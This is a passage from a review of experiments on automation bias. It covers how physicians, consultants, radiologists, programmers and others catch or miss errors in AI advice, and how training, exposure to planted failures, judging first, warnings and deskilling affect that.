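Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly split 50 American physicians into two equal groups. One group had access to GPT-4 but no special training in using it, and the other used only their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the suggested next steps.

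The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated gain of 2 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, on cases that doctors had already selected and summarised.

The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a chatbot that was much better at diagnosis than they were. Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting may explain this. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used the chatbot less than once a month, if at all. Access raised scores by 5 points among more frequent users and lowered them by half a point among the rest. These results fit the idea that skill with the tool matters, but the subgroups were so small that neither figure differs clearly from zero.

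In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 60 doctors in Pakistan access to a language model. All 60 had been trained in AI, including specific training on language models. Among the 58 who finished, those with access averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it averaged 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians with access to it.

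Every physician in the Pakistani trial had received the training, and only access to the model was randomized. The trial therefore measures what access does for trained physicians. It can't show how much of the difference between its gain of nearly 29 points and the other trial's gain of 2 came from training.

The physicians in Pakistan also gained a larger share of the model's advantage over unaided physicians. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points above the physicians who worked without it, and physicians with access gained 2 of those points. In the Pakistani trial, the gap was about 40 points, and physicians with access gained nearly 29. Training could explain the difference, but so could the physicians' unaided scores, since someone who would otherwise score 43% has more reason to adopt the model's answer than someone who would score 74%. The Pakistani trial also began a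 year later, when more doctors would have tried a chatbot on their own.

Even if training deserves all the credit, what it produced was augmentation, not synergy, because the model still did better by itself.

### Physicians who received planted errors

A high score with a good model doesn't show that someone can catch a bad answer. A second trial by Qazi's team, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested whether trained physicians could. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into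 three of the six.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole drop came from the other three cases, where it would be about twice as large, at 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in the first-choice diagnosis. The physicians would then have chosen the right diagnosis in somewhat more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger still among those who read the advice.

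Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. But like the first trial, this one doesn't measure the effect of training, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would mean the course helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14.

The drop may also reflect the effect of wrong information in general, not of AI in particular. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter or an outdated textbook will also do worse, and that isn't automation bias. Testing this would require another group that receives the same errors from a human colleague. The harm to patients is the same either way, but if that group's performance dropped just as much, practice in checking any second opinion might do more good than a course on the peculiarities of language models.

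The comparison group worked with good advice rather than none, so the 14-point drop combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the loss of help from correct ones. In the first trial, trained physicians working without a model scored 42.6%. By the estimate above, physicians in the second trial scored about 57% on the cases with planted errors. The two trials may have used different cases, so these scores don't prove that flawed advice is better than none, but they leave open how much of the drop was harm.

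A trial to measure the effect of training would randomly assign physicians to four groups, trained or untrained and given sound or flawed advice. It would then test whether flawed advice lowers scores less among trained physicians. If scores varied as much as they did in the second trial, showing that a course halves a 14-point drop would take about 240 physicians under the usual statistical standards, which is large for this field but not for medicine.

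### Consultants who had a lesson in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that did randomise training, among 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In 2023, the consultants worked without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

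About half of the consultants got a task that the researchers had designed so that the AI would fail. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. Someone who simply gave GPT-4 the instructions and the files would get the wrong recommendation. The other consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which suited GPT-4 well.

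| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand task: correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

GPT-4 tended to get the brand task wrong, so the share of correct answers roughly measures how often people caught its errors. That share was lowest among people who had received training.

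The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The gap of about 11 points has a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the analysis, so a gap this large would turn up in about one in eleven experiments even if the overview had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the overview's effect runs from about 22 points worse to 1 point better. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that the overview didn't help much, and weak evidence that it did harm.

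BCG wondered whether training had made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but added that the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective. Consultants who had seen the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Overconfidence could explain it, because people who accept the AI's answer finish early, but they might also accept it out of boredom, or the overview might have made the tool quicker to use.

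Another possible explanation for the gap between the two AI groups is that better prompts produced more persuasive wrong answers, but an imperfect test counts against it. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, blame the tool's persuasiveness for making its mistakes hard to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer did find the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones. If this explained the gap, the wrong recommendations from consultants with the overview should have been the most polished, but they scored no higher than those from consultants with GPT-4 alone. The test is imperfect because it covers only 105 wrong answers and compares people selected by their results.

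The simplest explanation is that the overview taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, while the brand task required them to notice that the interviews undercut the spreadsheet. On the shoe tasks, the overview produced a small but statistically significant rise in quality. But a lesson on prompting doesn't give people a reason to reread the interviews, and if it leads them to hand over more of the work, they have fewer chances to notice the problem. This explains why the overview didn't help on the brand task. Whether it also did harm is uncertain, and there was only one such task. A current model might well solve it, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates, but users still have to recognise the tasks that current models get wrong.

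Prompting lessons can also reduce errors in the AI's answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Sixty people ranked items in survival puzzles, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. For some participants, the lesson dealt specifically with sycophancy. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's mistaken rankings less often, so its advice improved. This benefit came from better AI answers rather than from people catching bad ones. Errors that people brought into the conversation still affected the result, and Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that literacy and prompting alone may not be enough.

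### Teaching where one system fails

A more direct approach is to find out where an AI errs and teach people that. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had crowd workers answer questions about text passages with the help of an AI that was unreliable on certain kinds of question. The workers first went through selected examples, saw whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson for themselves about when to trust it. About half of them worked out where the AI went wrong, and those people did better afterwards. The others had sat through the same examples without drawing the right conclusion. (People who can infer a pattern from a few examples may also be better at the task, so the gain among the successful half could overstate what the lessons did.)

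Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore stopped asking people to work out the pattern. Their method starts with records of people doing the task alone and with the AI. An algorithm searches these records for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and the method refines the description by finding cases it wrongly includes or leaves out. In one example, the first description was of highways at night in various weather, and the final one specified that the highways were uncongested.

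Each group of cases becomes a short lesson. The learner tries a case and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The lesson then describes the whole group, gives the accuracy of people and AI on it, advises whether to rely on the AI for those cases, and shows more examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. The researchers call this onboarding, and they tested it on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and on answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

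| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. The trained team also scored higher than either the person or the AI alone, a result seen in few experiments, but the researchers tested only its difference from the untrained team for significance. That comparison was demanding because even people without lessons had seen a card showing the AI's accuracy overall and on several types of image.

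Learners pressed the button to accept the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons, and took about two seconds less per image. They apparently learned when to use the AI as well as when to ignore it. An alternative version of onboarding that found the groups of cases by a different method and left out the descriptions reached 80.4%, which is too close to 82.6% to show that the descriptions made the difference.

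The same approach had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point to the 20-point gap between people and the AI, and to GPT-3.5's explanations, which sometimes included statements like "the answer cannot be provided". People who read those statements already had a reason to be careful without the lesson.

Someone who knows that an AI is weak in law can doubt its answer to a law question, but still may not know the right answer. A person who gets half of the questions right improves on the AI only where the AI gets fewer than half right. People and the AI were about equally good at the traffic-light task, so ignoring the AI helped in many cases. This suggests that onboarding is most useful for people who could do the task themselves, such as a doctor checking a note, and least useful for people who turned to the AI because they couldn't.

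Onboarding also goes out of date. The lessons describe one model's weak spots, and an update can remove them or create new ones. A clinic would have to collect new records and find the weak spots again each time its supplier changed the model.

People may learn some of what onboarding teaches on their own. In Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, 60 people played a search game alongside an aircraft flown by an AI. A third of them first read a six-page description of how the AI worked and what it was good at, a third had a practice round with it, and a third got neither. Both kinds of preparation led people to give the AI the dangerous jobs sooner, which made sense because its aircraft was tougher than theirs. By the last two rounds the unprepared players were moving towards the same strategy, and average scores over the whole game were almost identical (1,287,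 1,295 and 1,275 points). Bowers and colleagues measured teamwork and not whether people caught the AI's errors. Trial and error is also harmless over four rounds of a game, whereas doctors who learned that way could harm patients.

### Letting people experience failures

Psychologists studied overreliance on automated systems long before language models existed. Some of their best evidence on training comes from a simulated spacecraft, in which operators monitor the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, but checking takes time away from their other tasks.

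If the aid doesn't report a fault, the operator may overlook it, which is an omission error. If the aid names the wrong fault, the operator may make the wrong repair, which is a commission error.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) told all their participants, who were engineering students, that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them afterwards how they had done. Everyone then worked through 14 more faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

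| Share of operators who made the error | Only warned of failures | Experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experience made a very large difference at the first missed alarm. The experienced operators had also checked the gauges more often while the aid indicated no problem, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the inexperienced operators. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

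The group that had seen failures in training lost its advantage by the second missed alarm, because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. Exposure in training therefore matters most for the first real failure. Users can learn on the job if that failure is survivable and somebody notices it, but practice failures are the only safe way to learn if it could kill someone or go unnoticed.

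But the last row of the table shows that operators who had learned to distrust the aid when it was silent were no better at distrusting its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Operators who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. People seem to learn about the particular failure they have met. A doctor who practises on notes with invented findings might be no better at noticing findings that the scribe leaves out.

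In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested the effect of wrong diagnoses in a larger sample of 88 students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row before it failed again. Of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure, 9 (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one (5%). The students who had seen the early failure were still checking more thoroughly two hours later, after 20 correct diagnoses.

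This experiment exposed people to the failure during the work, not in a separate course, and tested them on the same type of error. Still, it is a good sign that the effect of one bad experience can last through a long run of good ones. Even among people with no earlier failure, the error rate was far lower than the 74% of two years earlier. One reason may be that the students in the later experiment first had to pass a test in diagnosing faults by hand. If so, this supports training people in the work itself so that they can judge the machine's output.

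Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of them seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Training people to click on more gauges can't fix that, and an employer who counts clicks, or minutes spent on a document, will mistake this kind of looking for careful review.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) were more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Manzey was also an author of all three exposure experiments, so the two positions don't come from rival groups of researchers. They are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposure cut the first omission error from 80% to 18% and the following of a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, but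 eliminated neither.

Applying these results to language models requires some guesswork. The simulated aid had two functions and a handful of possible faults, and the gauges always showed the truth. An AI scribe can go wrong in many more ways, and often the doctor can check its notes only against memory. The experiments also tested students from one university within hours of the failure, so they don't show whether the effect lasts a month. Exposure to failures could also make people reject more good answers, which by the break-even rule can cancel the benefit of catching more errors when the AI is rarely wrong.

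Still, exposing users to planted errors has a practical advantage over a general course, because it also shows what share of the errors each person catches. If someone catches invented details but misses omissions, the next practice set can contain more omissions.

### Learning a routine

An employer can teach people a fixed way of working with an AI, rather than trying to change what they know or feel about it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The employees worked in pairs on a plan for using AI in their department. Half of the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half had to meet by video call, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

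Pairs with the routine produced far fewer documents, and those were of lower quality. Only 37 of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify worked as intended; 77 couldn't meet their partner, and 51 met but used Copilot separately. The experiment therefore mostly tested what happens when an employer imposes a routine that people can't carry out. It provides little evidence of how well the routine works when people follow it.

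In a second task, the same employees worked alone. Those from the routine group first learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" that needs context and feedback, while the others had an ordinary lesson on its features. The best documents from the routine group were better than the best from the other group. But one group came in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so time of day could have affected both results. A language model also graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length.

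Farach and colleagues at Microsoft studied the quality of documents, not whether anyone caught Copilot's mistakes. Quality can improve even when people miss errors, as happened among BCG's consultants, whose recommendations became more coherent but less often correct. A routine meant to catch errors would need to be tested on documents with known errors and be short enough for people to follow when they are busy.

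## When people accept wrong AI answers

Even physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. People accept wrong answers for several reasons, and a fix that works for one may not work for another.

### How overreliance arises

As in the spacecraft simulation, people may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system doesn't flag it. A missing alert is harder to notice than a wrong recommendation because it gives the user no answer to question.

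Seeing an answer early can also shape how people read the evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them look into the questions themselves. Their online research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

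Finally, people skip checks to save effort, which is often sensible. If a check takes five minutes and catches any error, finding one error takes an average of 50 minutes when the AI is wrong once in ten answers. When it is wrong once in a hundred, finding one takes more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent checking correct answers. That may be partly why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

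Rare errors also make it more likely that a reviewer who disagrees with the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the AI is right on 19.2% of questions (0.96 × 0.20), and only the reviewer is right on 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80), so when they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven. A reviewer with no other information will be right most often by always accepting the AI's answer, but will then never catch an error.

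### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In a classic 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

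| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but still rated over half the cases incorrectly. A hospital with a good AI would therefore barely see the benefit of senior staff if it measured only overall accuracy.

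The figures probably overstate the harm from real systems. The researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of these mammograms may have been hard to rate. Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that needs confirmation in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a more recent study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

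In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set, leaving them unmarked rather than giving a wrong diagnosis. The median reader caught ten of these cancers (71%) alone and between five and six (39%) with the AI.

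The AI's mistaken marks did not make readers less accurate. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. The software gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured them. In one healthy case where the highest score was 35 out of 100, the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two with the AI.

But readers would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The researchers also chose the 14 cancers because the AI had failed on them. AI support can make radiologists worse at finding such cancers and still increase the total number they find, which rose with AI support in the MASAI trial.

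### What subject expertise protects against

An expert can check an AI's explanation against what they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the results from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had some medical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

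This protection was incomplete, because physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own view deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation. The screening readers' results suggest another limit, since knowing what a cancer looks like helps only if the reader looks at the right place for long enough. Expertise seems to help most when people can check a particular wrong answer against something they know, and it may help much less with noticing that a system has stopped working.

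### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. More than a third of the physicians were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail increasingly often. Its suggestions were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture shown with each sound came from a different recording, which gave the physicians another clue that something was wrong.

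The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, they followed it 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. The physicians' level of experience made no measurable difference.

In the first block, the physicians were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians who had not yet seen its answer. They corrected some of its errors but also gave up some of their own right answers after seeing the AI's.

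Half of the physicians had to record an answer before seeing the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think for themselves. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but many in this group changed their answers after seeing the AI's. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

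That gap could be due to chance. The reported spread of scores implies that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better, so any benefit in that block was probably small. The two groups scored about the same over all 40 recordings, so judging first may have helped slightly in the earlier ones.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians abandoned right answers because the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers did not fall. If so, deferring to the AI was reasonable given what they knew, although it was right on only 20 of the 40 recordings. Someone who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should defer when they disagree, unless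 they have a specific reason not to.

### Why judging first helped trainee teachers

Dong Yan (2026) had reported the opposite result two months earlier in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An expert panel had decided which plan and reason best fitted the evidence. The AI's recommendations matched the panel's choice in six scenarios and were misleading in the other six. In one scenario, a student seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The AI misleadingly attributed the silence to a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

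| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first greatly reduced the harm from bad advice and did no clear harm when the advice was good, though the experiment can't rule out a modest one. The main result held in every reanalysis that Yan reported. It is also well outside the range consistent with the last block of the heart-sound trial, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole conflict between the two studies.

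The most plausible explanation is that the two groups believed different things about the AI. The physicians had heard that it was 96% accurate and then saw it do well on the first ten recordings. Yan labelled the recommendations as AI-generated but describes no claim about their accuracy, and half of the recommendations were misleading. The trainees therefore had less reason to assume they were wrong when they disagreed with the AI.

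The tasks also differed. A trainee who had chosen a reason could reread the scenario and check whether the AI's reason fitted it better. A physician who thought they heard a faint murmur had only that impression to compare with the AI's answer. But the type of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians who diagnosed skin conditions were also judging by eye, and they deferred less when they formed their own view first.

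A direct test would repeat the heart-sound trial and tell half of the physicians that the AI's accuracy is unknown. If judging first helped that half, the problem would lie in how hospitals and suppliers describe their systems. The test would also need to spread the AI's errors throughout the session, because the AI's accuracy declined steadily for the physicians but not for the trainees.

### Warnings helped, but unevenly

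If an inflated accuracy figure can cause overreliance, a warning might reduce it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with an invented disease. People sorted tissue images by whether they had more dark or light cells, which they could do well alone. An AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same near-even mix of cells. The table shows error rates on those ten images for people with and without the AI.

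| Warning | AI, no warning | AI with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 29% | 20% | not tested |
| General warning, second experiment | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| General warning, third experiment | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but their experiment doesn't establish that the wording mattered. The "20% wrong" message clearly worked better than no message, at least in the second half of the AI-assisted images, and the "80% correct" message did not. However, the results for the two messages didn't differ significantly from each other.

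The general warning seems to have worked in the second experiment and failed in the third, but chance could easily account for the difference. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points. Even with a warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these images as people who had no AI.

One reason for the limited effect may be that people already knew the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, people who saw no message estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still copied many of its errors. They followed it more in the second half of the images than in the first. A general warning doesn't show people which answers to doubt. The AI's mistakes here were all of one kind, so a warning about that kind might have worked better.

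### People who checked the work and still missed the defect

In all these experiments, people deferred to an AI's answer or to its silence. Someone supervising a coding agent can also check its work carefully and find nothing to object to.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python programs with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks couldn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

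Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, so few people simply accepted the code. The 43 failures happened at different points.

| How far the person got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual defect | 5 |
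| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer never had evidence against the code. This differs from deference, in which people give up their own view because the AI disagrees, as many physicians in the heart-sound trial did when they abandoned the right answer. Telling these programmers to trust their own judgement would not have helped, because they already judged the code to be sound. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

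People who knew more about programming fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also did better after seeing the results of their first three tasks, fixing 51% of the defects in the second round compared with 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but they chose the right tests more often. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

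A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had caught a bad program, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. By contrast, the students studied by Reichenbach and colleagues were still checking more thoroughly 20 correct diagnoses after an early failure. Nothing had flagged that error for the students, whereas seeing the checks catch a bad program may have taught some of the programmers to rely on them.

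### Which failures better interfaces could fix

Missed cancers in unmarked images are partly a design problem. If readers dismiss many false marks but overlook cancers the software leaves unmarked, the supplier could lower the threshold so that the software marks more. The screening study recommends designs that miss fewer cancers but warns against adding marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

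A program is better placed than a physician to detect that an AI has deteriorated. In the second block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was wrong on four of ten recordings. At the advertised accuracy, that many errors would occur about once in 2,000 sets of ten. A hospital that regularly ran the AI on recordings with known answers could have found the fault at that point.

Comparing the physicians' first judgements with the AI's answers could have revealed that the AI was making more errors, even without known correct answers. If those judgements were right 80% of the time, disagreement with the AI would have risen from about a quarter of the recordings in the first block to four-fifths in the last. A program could count these disagreements across a department. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer can therefore be useful even if they then change their minds, as long as the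 system keeps their first answer.

To reduce deference on single cases, Dratsch suggested to RSNA, a radiologists' society, that systems show the probability of each output. This would help only if the probabilities are lower when the AI is wrong, and the confidence signals that Shi and colleagues tested were often poor. Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy improved where the model was wrong, but not overall.

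The most useful interface for the programmers might be one that shows what nobody has tested. Dissanayake and colleagues propose explaining what a passed check establishes, pointing out untested requirements and helping people build a test that could expose errors, though they haven't tried any of this. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund might have been enough. However, if the agent that wrote the code also lists the gaps, it may leave out the requirement it misunderstood.

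Such prompts target the 34 failures in which nobody produced the evidence. They would help people less if they had the evidence on their screen but didn't understand it, or saw the defect but couldn't repair it. Those people needed to know more about programming.

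## Whether working with AI erodes the skill to check it

Programmers learn to recognise defects largely by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, and a coding agent takes over that work. A team that catches errors well in its first year with an agent may therefore catch fewer in its fifth, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Mitchell and colleagues draw this argument from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about operators who monitor automated industrial plants and take control when something goes wrong. Operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual despite having had little practice. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching alone couldn't make up for the lack of practice, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. The automated plants of the time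 also depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never have had.

The argument that working with AI erodes the skill to check it assumes that checking takes skill, that skill takes practice, and that AI removes practice. There is some evidence that checking takes skill, since the advanced programmers who worked with a coding agent fixed far more hidden defects than the beginners did. How much practice a skill takes varies, because some skills fade much faster than others. Whether AI removes practice depends on how people use it, and someone who questions an AI about its answer may learn more than someone working alone.

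People can also do worse without AI for different reasons. An experienced doctor may lose a skill, a trainee may never acquire it, and either may have the skill but try less hard without AI. Refresher practice might restore a lost skill, but it won't help a trainee who never learned it or a doctor who has stopped making the effort. Many studies measure only the drop in performance, so their results can't show which of these reasons explains it.

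### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others as part of a trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in about the three months before and after its introduction.

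| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 25.3% in the last row is close enough to each of the other two rates that chance could explain either difference. Taken at face value, it would mean that AI made up for only half of the decline it had caused.

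Budzyń and colleagues add that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because the unaided examinations are worse than they used to be. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already worked with AI.

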